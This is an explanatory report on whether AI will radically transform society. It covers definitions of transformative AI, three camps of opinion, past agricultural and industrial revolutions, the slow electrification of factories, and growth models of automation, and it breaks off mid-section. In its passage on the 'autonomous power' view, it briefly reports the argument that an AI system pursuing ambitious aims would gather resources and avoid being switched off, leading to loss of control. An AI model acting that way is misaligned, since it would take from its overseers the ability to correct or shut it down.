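# Whether AI will radically change human societies, and how it affects nuclear, biological and climate risk

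## What counts as radical disruption and as a global risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of computing techniques that get machines to do things that would take intelligence in a person, such as translating a text, writing software or planning a route. People often ask whether advanced AI could, over some decades, change work, government and the human role as deeply as farming or industry did. Along with this, they ask how such a change would affect large dangers that already exist, above all nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

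Whether AI radically changes society is a separate question from whether it increases global risk. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) point out in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* that faster science could bring new ways to generate and store energy, which would make catastrophic climate change less likely, but could also make dangerous pathogens easier to engineer. A radically changed society might therefore face less climate risk and more biological risk. AI could also increase nuclear risk without changing society much. It could leave most jobs roughly as they are and still help a military find missile launchers that an enemy had thought safe. AI that works less well than its buyers believe could also be dangerous, for example if a warning system reports an attack when there is none.

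### How far a transformation reaches

Radical disruption means a change in how people work, govern themselves and make decisions on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Farming turned hunter-gatherers into members of large settled societies. Industrialisation moved production into mechanised factories and began the economic growth that has continued since. Transformative AI is AI that could bring about a change of that size, whatever its design. It might be a single system that matches people at every mental task, or a collection of narrower programs that together do most paid work. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky gave an early version of the definition in 2016, which required a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He left it unclear how to distinguish a change of that size from a large but lesser one.

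Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to make this more exact. For them every real transformation is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity passes this test, since removing it now would disrupt hospitals and trade and probably kill a great many people. Transformations then differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and in extremity (how large the change is). From these the two researchers build three grades:

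- *Narrowly transformative* AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. They thought wider use of existing surveillance technology could already do this.
- *Transformative* AI would reach most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a rise in productivity across the economy would be one sign of it.
- *Radically transformative* AI would also bend the long-run measures of human progress and well-being, such as health and income, as the Industrial Revolution did.

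Only radically transformative AI would amount to radical disruption. Karnofsky called this "transformative AI", and this report uses the shorter term in his sense.

Electricity is also the usual example of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electric power led to light bulbs and telephones. Many scholars expect AI to be the next, but a general-purpose technology can fall well short of radical disruption, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put electricity below that threshold. They also find no clear case of one technology causing a radical transformation alone. Such transformations came from clusters of technologies together with social changes. AI may be unusual because it is already something like a cluster, with the same underlying methods producing language systems, machine vision and robots.

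They grade technologies by reach, which is a poor guide to how many people a technology could kill. For example, nuclear weapons are in the lowest grade.

### How bad a catastrophe could be

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would seriously harm human well-being worldwide, such as Clarke and Whittlestone's example of a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The two categories differ more in permanence than in death toll. The pathogen would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered, but a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even if it killed comparatively few people.

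Clarke and Whittlestone focus on effects of AI that would still matter a century or more from now, and they sort these into four kinds. First, AI could make a global catastrophe more or less likely. Second, it could make human extinction more or less likely. Third, it could cause lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to reverse. Fourth, it could cause some other lasting change in how good the world is, which they call a trajectory change. Their example of a trajectory change is the elimination of all disease, which shows that an enormous long-run effect can be beneficial.

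They then name five channels through which AI might produce such effects:

- *Science*, where automated research could speed up cures and weapons alike.
- *Cooperation and conflict*. Better translation and new ways of making binding commitments could help rivals agree, while automated military decisions could escalate a clash that nobody intended.
- *Power and inequality*. Growth could lift people out of poverty, or the gains could go to the few who own the machines.
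- *Public knowledge*, meaning how a society produces information and judges claims. AI already helps to track epidemics, and it also makes convincing falsehoods cheap.
- *The values that steer the future*. People might gain more deliberate control over where their societies are heading, or lose it to AI systems with goals that nobody intended.

The paper reaches no verdict on science, treats either outcome as possible for values, and leans towards harm on the remaining channels. A reader might fairly give that lean little weight, because the paper surveys other people's work and found very little writing on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way. Some of the pessimism may reflect what researchers had chosen to study by 2022, which makes the paper's verdicts less reliable than its list of channels.

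### Three views of where AI is heading

People's expectations of these channels depend on what kind of technology they think AI is. *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts opinion into three camps but warns that many people hold views from more than one. The study is by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists in 1945, and was paid for by the Future of Life Institute.

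On the "mirage" view, AI is an oversold product with shaky finances. People who hold this view expect the limits of current systems to persist. They attribute the appearance of general ability to tests that developers can game, hand-picked demonstrations and the human habit of hearing a mind behind fluent language. They draw comparisons with cryptocurrency and with the "AI winters", when funding dried up after grand promises. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that the name has been a marketing term since computer scientists put it in a grant proposal in the 1950s, and that it lumps together separate systems built for predicting protein shapes, playing chess and translating. Those who see AI as a mirage fear wasted investment, pressure to use systems before they work, and governments so absorbed by superintelligence that they neglect fraud, bias and the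 exploitation of workers. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) gives the financial worry some support, relaying a long-running Stanford study's finding that AI "is not yet paying its way", although the chipmaker Nvidia drove over 15% of the gains in US stocks in 2025.

The "normal technology" view takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and diffusion (the spread of a technology into everyday use) each have their own speed limit. Large effects on the economy and society would therefore take decades, as they did with electricity, and people and organisations would stay in control. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) clarifies that "normal"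 does not mean mundane or predictable, as some readers had thought. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls AI transformative but expects delays in fields such as medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. FAS associates this view with the dangers of a capable but unreliable tool used by fallible people: systems that did well in a pilot fail in service, staff trust the machine too readily, some states adopt AI much faster than others, and people with little skill gain abilities that only experts had.

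People who hold the "autonomous power" view think AI may become an actor in its own right. They expect it to far exceed human abilities and to have large effects within years rather than decades, and they doubt that even well-meaning developers could keep it under control. They point to the pace of progress, especially in software, and argue that if AI takes over AI research, each generation of systems could speed up the next. They also argue that a system pursuing almost any ambitious aim has reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it succeed. They fear loss of control, extreme concentration of power and, at worst, extinction, though many also expect extraordinary gains in medicine and wealth. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact within a decade than the Industrial Revolution. Several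 of the same forecasters now think the decisive step, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, will probably come in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

The "normal technology" and "autonomous power" camps disagree mostly about how fast change will happen, and about who or what will be in charge at the end. FAS allows that even "normal" AI could produce a transition as large as past industrial revolutions, though gradually and unevenly, so the three camps' answers on radical disruption aren't simply no, maybe and yes.

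As of December 2026, AI is very strong where a computer can check the answer and weaker where the work calls for judgement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with a "time horizon", the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). The best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR researchers, reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.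 Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof, which is 17 million lines of code, with several proof-checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Yet when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Expert reviewers also rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in a trial by Kapoor and colleagues.

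These results are strong evidence against the "mirage" camp's expectation that AI would stay within its old limits. They don't weaken its worries about money and careless use, since an impressive technology can still cause investors large losses. They do little to decide between the "normal technology" and "autonomous power" camps, because these disagree about how soon the weakness in open-ended work will disappear and how quickly organisations can change.

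### What kinds of evidence exist

No experiment can test the whole question, because it would require comparing several copies of the world, some with advanced AI and some without, over decades. Many of the outcomes that matter most have never happened, so researchers can't estimate their likelihood from how often they occurred in the past, and causing one to study it would be unethical. Researchers instead test parts of the question and argue about how to combine the results.

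History offers only two complete cases of social change on this scale. Economists can work out what would follow if AI did a given share of all tasks, and any error in that assumption carries over into their answers. Arguments about institutions can show that people might lose influence in a particular way, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely this is. Studies of how firms and workers use AI deal with real events, though developers may already have replaced the systems studied. Forecasters can combine all of this into a probability, but nobody has a track record of predicting transformations this large.

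Researchers study the other dangers with different methods. No one can run a trial of nuclear war, so they use deterrence theory, the record of false alarms and simulated crises. For biological risk, they can run something closer to a proper experiment. They give some volunteers AI and others only the internet, and the difference in performance is the "uplift" from AI. The volunteers must work on a harmless substitute for the real task. For climate change, analysts can add up the electricity that data centres use and model the emissions that AI might cause or prevent.

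Even a careful test can measure the wrong thing. FAS notes, for example, that a model's doing well on the admission test for American law schools does not prove it could practise law. The time horizon has a subtler problem. Fithian reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold step. Any forecast that extends the line on METR's chart has to allow for this, and it needs a separate argument about how fast the new abilities will spread.

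The International AI Safety Report of 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect. According to FAS, governments that act early may commit themselves to weak or misdirected measures, while those that wait for better evidence may expose their societies to harms that are hard to reverse.

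## What earlier technological revolutions suggest

People who expect AI to transform society often point out that technology has already done so twice. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is a typical example of the argument. Farming and steam power let societies support more people and let each person produce more. More people with better tools then had more ideas, which raised output again. Until now people have had to do all the inventing, which has limited how fast output can grow, and AI might lift that limit.

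The two precedents prove that radical disruption is possible, but an argument that another is likely requires a pattern in the historical record that AI could plausibly continue.

### Growth over the very long run

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked for such a pattern in estimates of world output over the past two million years. He treated history as a series of "growth modes", in each of which the economy doubles at a steady pace until a faster mode overtakes it. He fitted two versions of this model. One adds the outputs of the modes together, as though hunting, farming and industry existed side by side without affecting one another. The other combines the old mode's output, x, with the new mode's output, y, using the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. The higher a is, the sharper the switch between modes.

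| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, blended version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The simple sum also needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to cover about 1730 to 1903. In the blended version, which Hanson preferred, the parameter *a* is 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. He reads this as a sign that farming displaced hunting, since both needed the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

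In the blended version, each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson then assumed the next jump would be about as large as the earlier ones, which gives an economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he writes more cautiously that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

The range is less precise than it looks because it comes from only three ratios, one of which compares the growth of early human populations with the growth of animals' brains over 550 million years. The simple sum gives anything from under three weeks to four years. Timing is a bigger problem. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the blended version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both before Hanson revised the paper in 2000.

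In 2020 David Roodman fitted a single curve instead, in work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His series runs from 10,000 BCE, when he assumes four million people lived on about $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when world output was about $74 trillion. In his model the economy tends to grow faster as it gets larger. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and output reaches infinity around 2047. Infinite output is impossible, so Roodman takes the result as a sign that the model breaks down at some point. He also takes it as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could end in a spike or a collapse.

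He also tested the curve by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also far above the model's predictions. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks like a break with the past even in a model designed to smooth it out, and recent decades look like a slowdown. The research group AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation.

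The early figures may be too poor to support either curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) tested the economist Michael Kremer's claim that growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He traced the early figures to their sources and compared them with newer archaeological data. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best-grounded data were slightly at odds with the claim. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend lasting thousands of years.

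Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. If the growth rate is s × y^B, where y is world output and s is a constant, then Garfinkel tested Kremer's claim that B equals 1. But growth accelerates whenever B is above zero, and Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55, which makes each doubling take roughly two-thirds as long as the one before. The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are mostly noise. He added that after 1500, when the records are more reliable, continuous acceleration fits the data much better than a few periods of steady growth.

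These points about the mathematics are fair, but they don't make the ancient data more reliable. Roodman himself calls the data very bad, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all the great accelerations are in the past. Hanson's work has the same weakness, because he used the same population estimates as Kremer for the farming era. The industrial acceleration is beyond doubt, and farming very probably brought another, though perhaps at different times in different regions. This is too little evidence to predict when a third would come or how large it would be.

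### What changed besides output

Growth rates don't capture most of what makes a change radical. Once farmers could produce a surplus, some people were free to do work other than finding food, and 80,000 Hours traces cities, metalwork, writing and early government to this. Rulers could also count, tax and seize stored grain. Kings, priests, soldiers and slaves became ordinary parts of life in the early states, though the first of these states appeared in Mesopotamia thousands of years after people there began to farm. Crowded settlements spread disease, and organised armies fought over them.

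Industrialization moved people again, and by 1851 about half the population of England and Wales lived in towns. Many worked there for an employer, by the clock instead of by the season. Workers who lived close together formed unions and parties and pressed for the vote. Many working men in British towns gained it in 1867, and nearly all men had it by 1918. Some other industrial countries became dictatorships, so industrial technology did not determine how a country was governed. Factories and railways also let states equip and move armies of millions, and industrial science eventually produced nuclear weapons.

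Nuclear war and climate change, two of the largest global risks today, are thus consequences of industrialisation. Nobody watching the first steam engines could have foreseen them. In discussing AI, Narayanan and Kapoor write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

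### Who gained, and when

British workers waited a long time for a clear share of the gains from industrialization. Allen (2005), in *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income*, reviews figures showing that from 1800 to 1840, a whole working life, output per worker rose by 37%, real wages (what pay could buy) stagnated, and the rate of profit doubled.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts finds a much smaller gap between wages and output. By his estimates, wages rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820 and output per worker by 16%, according to a summary by ITIF (2020), an American think tank on technology policy. Productivity grew by under 0.4% a year from 1770 to 1830 and reached about 0.8% only by 1860. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, adds that the population was growing so fast that even slow wage growth could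 count as a good outcome.

The two sets of figures overlap for only twenty years, so both may be right. In Allen's account, the gains were large and the owners of capital took most of them, while in Crafts's there was little to share in the first place. If AI raises productivity quickly, Allen's decades are the closer parallel, and a country could become much richer for a generation before most of its workers do. Crafts's point about population might also apply if copies of AI systems compete for work as extra people did.

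### Why factories took decades to use electricity well

Crafts describes British productivity as accelerating only gradually, even though James Watt had patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Early engines mostly pumped water out of mines, and railways, which carried the effects of steam across the economy, spread only after 1830. According to the IMF (2025), steam, electricity and computing all needed new kinds of organisation and ways of working before people could get the most out of them.

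American factories are the best-documented example. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change from the accounts of engineers and owners who lived through it. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor, just under the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. All the shafts and belts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

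Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, so a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some moved to "group drive", with a smaller motor and a short shaft for each cluster of machines. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving hardly mattered.

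The big gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against this for all but the largest machines, because the separate motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the whole group. But without shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and construct lighter buildings. In 1901 a Columbia professor summarised reports from manufacturers, who often got 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These were enthusiasts' estimates, but later figures for the whole of manufacturing are consistent with them.

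Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) measured manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. This ratio grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

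Owners had sensible reasons for the delay. Their old factories still worked, and scrapping them did not pay. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and many firms did not get the chance to build new single-storey plants around unit drive until the investment boom of the 1920s.

David and Wright attribute the surge of the 1920s partly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which was unrelated to electricity. The First World War and then new laws cut off this immigration, and after 1920 industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Because the surge depended partly on a political decision about immigration, forecasters can't assume the same forty-year delay for AI.

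### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor draw heavily on this kind of history. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes four steps. The first two are inventing AI methods and turning them into products. In the third, people and firms decide to adopt the products. Diffusion in the full sense comes last, when organisations, business models and sometimes laws change to make good use of them. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan compares this last step to the electrification of factories. The slides also contrast the 40% of American adults said to be using generative AI with the 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours it accounted for.

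The steps also affect one another. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn from use, as self-driving cars did over decades, so slow adoption also slows invention. In the world the essay describes, AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, and people spend a growing share of their jobs supervising it. The two authors call this their median expectation but give no probabilities.

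A slow change can still be radical, as Britain's gradual industrialisation was. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for this reason that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan expects systems that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. The diffusion argument is a reason to expect more time to adapt, but it is much weaker evidence that the change over several decades will be small.

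In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published in November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues still hold that people and organisations will set the pace of change, but other parts of their position have changed. The 2025 essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and called superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. The newer piece takes seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and its three authors plan to test regularly how close this is.

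They have also become more critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. The title refers to a chart with two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles. They accuse many heads of AI companies of ignoring the obstacles, and defenders of the status quo of wanting to preserve them. They find few people in their own quadrant, who take both seriously. For example, discussion of AI-designed drugs usually stops at the need for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps with more testing by computer simulation.

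This makes the position more plausible but less useful as a forecast. If governments and firms can remove an obstacle, how long electricity took is no longer a good estimate of how long AI will take.

AI also avoids some of the obstacles that slowed electricity. Factories had to wait for power stations and wires, whereas a company can send a new AI model over the internet to computers and phones that people already own. AI might even do much of the work needed to adopt it. In the 1920s, a limited number of engineers had to redesign the factories. According to 80,000 Hours, if developers build a system that can replace a human engineer, it may be feasible to run thousands to hundreds of millions of copies at once. Those copies could rewrite a firm's software, draft new procedures and train its staff. In a small early example, Anthropic built Cowork, a version of its coding tool for people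 who don't program, in under two weeks by having the tool write most of the code.

However, a computer can check code, and AI was still weak in late 2026 at open-ended work that can't be checked this way, such as reorganising a hospital. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the 2025 essay, argues that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble the complicated work that professionals do. Even an excellent plan needs someone with the authority to carry it out, and regulators, insurers and staff may all object. New firms could avoid some of these obstacles by organising around AI from the start, much as the new plants of the 1920s did around the electric motor, but a new hospital would still need a licence. It seems reasonable to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, but with a delay of years in the parts of the economy where mistakes have serious consequences.

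### How much two or three cases can prove

FAS advises policymakers to ask which historical cases an argument relies on. With AI, the choice of cases largely determines the forecast. Someone who compares AI with electricity will expect decades of gradual improvement, while someone who compares it with farming and industry will expect growth to jump a hundredfold. Neither group of cases is well defined. David and Wright complain that lists of general-purpose technologies have grown to include lasers and flexible manufacturing, and they doubt that history has been long enough for so many revolutions. Farming and industry are chosen because growth sped up after them, so they can't show how often a promising technology fails to speed up growth.

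The transitions to farming and industry can support opposite forecasts. Two transitions in about 12,000 years average one every 6,000 years, or a chance of under 2% in any given century. Hanson counts doublings of output instead of years. In his blended version, hunting lasted about nine doublings and farming fewer than eight, while industry had already gone through more than nine by 2000, so by this count a new mode of growth is overdue. Two transitions are too few to show which way of counting is right.

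History is a better guide to what happens once a powerful technology exists, because there are more cases and better records. Steam, electricity and computing all took decades to deliver their full benefits, and much of the reason can be found in British and American figures. But in each case people did the inventing and reorganising. If AI can take over much of that work, the delays could be much shorter, but we can't tell from earlier technologies whether it can.

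## Economic models of growth, wages and automation

Economists can assume that AI takes over much of the inventing and reorganising, and work out what would follow. Their answers differ widely. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulate an American economy whose growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, growth accelerates towards infinity within six years. Both teams use the same kind of equations, so it is possible to trace why their results differ.

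### How research could speed itself up

Models of long-run growth usually contain an equation for the production of new ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1-b) × L^m

Here A is the level of technology, or how much an economy can produce from given inputs, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The exponent m is the return to effort. When m is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. When m is lower, progress less than doubles, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

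Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, L^m / A^b. If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as A grows. To keep it steady, a society has to employ more and more researchers.

AI could supply the researchers. Better algorithms let the same computer chips run more AI researchers, so L might grow in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^m / A^b, or A^(m-b), so it rises with A only if m exceeds b. With m at 1 and b at 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 70% as long as the one before, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. If m equals b, growth is steady. If b exceeds m, progress slows even though AI does all the research. With m at 0.5 and b at 1, each doubling takes about 40% longer than the last.

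Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two types of growth explosion. In "Type I" the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any moment. In "Type II" output becomes infinite by a certain date, as it does here when m exceeds b. Infinite output means that the model, like Roodman's curve, stops applying at some point.

Economists can use historical data to estimate whether m exceeds b, or equivalently whether m/b is above 1. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, explains the usual method. If algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, the ratio is above 1. For technology across the whole US economy, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the ratio at only about 0.32, meaning that each doubling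 of technology has taken about three doublings of research effort. In an example by Aghion and colleagues, automating research alone produces infinite output, but only if b is below 1. Bloom's estimate implies a b of about 3 if m is 1.

AI research may be easier to speed up than research in general, but it has its own limits. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research effort must improve AI systems in two ways at once. They must become capable of more research tasks, or people remain the limiting factor. They must also become cheaper to run, or the number of AI systems doing research stays fixed, and a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth, just as a fixed human population can't. Epoch AI adds that the feedback could take longer to build up if many AI systems can't usefully do research in parallel.

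### Why replacing all labour matters more

In ordinary production, a firm that buys more machines without hiring anyone gets less out of each extra machine, because somebody has to run them. Capital earns about 35% of income in American business, which economists usually take to mean that 10% more capital yields about 3.5% more output. A country can build machines out of its savings but can't add workers that way, which limits how much it can grow by investing.

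If machines do all the work, capital no longer has diminishing returns. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, since a second factory needs no staff. Output becomes A × K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of capital. If a country reinvests a fixed share of its output, K grows at a rate that rises with A. Aghion and colleagues show that steady technological progress is then enough for a Type I explosion.

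Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, combine the two brakes in one condition. Growth accelerates if m/b plus the return to all the inputs that investment can increase exceeds 1. While production still needs people, m/b is about 0.32 and the return about 0.35, so the sum is 0.67 and growth doesn't accelerate. Once machines replace all labour, the return rises to about 1 and the sum to 1.32. Scarce land or energy might pull the return below 1, but it would have to fall to 0.68 to stop the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek find the same pattern in their literature review (revised in 2026). Fully automating production would greatly raise growth in nearly every model, while automating research might not do so on its own.

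Growth could be very fast even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough computing power to match one human brain costs roughly $15,000. At that price, an economy that reinvests a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, without any technological progress. But they used a middle estimate of how much computation a brain performs. At the upper estimate, which is ten times higher, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

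Davidson and colleagues look at a case between these extremes, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the research in other fields. Progress in one field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In their simulation, these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so growth becomes explosive within six years. The 5% figure is modest, but assuming that AI does all software research is a strong assumption, because that research includes deciding what to investigate and judging results that no computer can check.

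### What one slow task can do

The case for a modest rise starts from the tasks that AI does not speed up. Economists use the "elasticity of substitution" to measure how easily one thing can replace another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, so no amount of software can make up for a missing electrician.

The arithmetic is easiest at an elasticity of one half. Suppose that all tasks start out equal, that AI makes a share s of them x times as productive, and that the same people and machines go on doing the rest exactly as before. Output, compared with its old level, is then

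1 / (s/x + 1 - s)

As x grows, s/x approaches zero, so output can never exceed 1/(1-s) times its old level. Similarly, if a traveller spends half of a journey's time waiting on platforms, a faster train can at most halve the total time.

| Share of tasks automated | AI 10 times as productive | AI 100 times as productive | Upper limit | Upper limit if freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times | 4 times |
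| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last column uses a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu in which the people and equipment replaced by AI move to the remaining tasks. If a tenth of tasks are left, each gets ten times the inputs, and the limit rises from 10 to 100. That is too high for the first years, because an accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician. The limits also assume unlimited AI. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in existence in 2023 could have simulated perhaps 100 million workers at most.

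Most of the output gain from automation comes from the last tasks to be automated. Automating the first half of all tasks can only double output, while going from 90% to 99% can multiply it by ten. If AI could eventually do nearly all tasks, growth would be slow for a long time and then very fast, even if AI took them over at a constant pace. A few years of unremarkable growth are therefore weak evidence against a later growth explosion.

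Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the present economy, using each activity's share of costs as s and an elasticity of 0.3. Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. They treat cognitive work as a third of the economy. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by only about 18%. But the gain depends heavily on the elasticity. At one half it is 50%, and at three quarters output more than triples. In this calculation, everyone whom AI replaces also stays idle. If the freed third of the economy's resources moved to other work without loss, the gain would be nearly 80% even at an elasticity of 0.3.

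There is reasonable evidence for a low elasticity of substitution. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and in Jones and Tonetti's model the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. The history of computers also fits. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as economists would expect if cheap computing can't replace other inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a different survey, which gives a range of 0.45 to 0.87. All of these estimates come from economies in which machines couldn't do most human work, so they may not hold once machines can.

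### How long the last tasks hold out

A bottleneck matters less if AI soon removes it. Jones and Tonetti therefore also built a model in which ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and some of the extra output pays for new ideas.

In their first run, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, which is their estimate for American business since 1950. Income in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. In the second run, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

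In the slow run, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or always leave 3% of tasks to people. After that, growth explodes with full automation, but with 3% of tasks left over it sinks towards half a per cent a year, the rate at which the two economists assume people get better at their own work. We could not tell from growth figures over the next few decades which of these two worlds we were in.

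The slow run is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". The tool put the automated share of business tasks at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half the tool's estimate, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. The strength of the feedback in the slow run is also 0.95, just below the threshold of 1 above which growth explodes. The run is useful for showing that powerful feedback can take generations to have a visible effect, but I would not put much weight on the date 2075.

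### Disputes about numbers and disputes about what AI can do

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two groups disagree mostly because they differ in how seriously they take bottlenecks. But people can disagree about bottlenecks because they assume different numbers or because they expect AI to have different capabilities.

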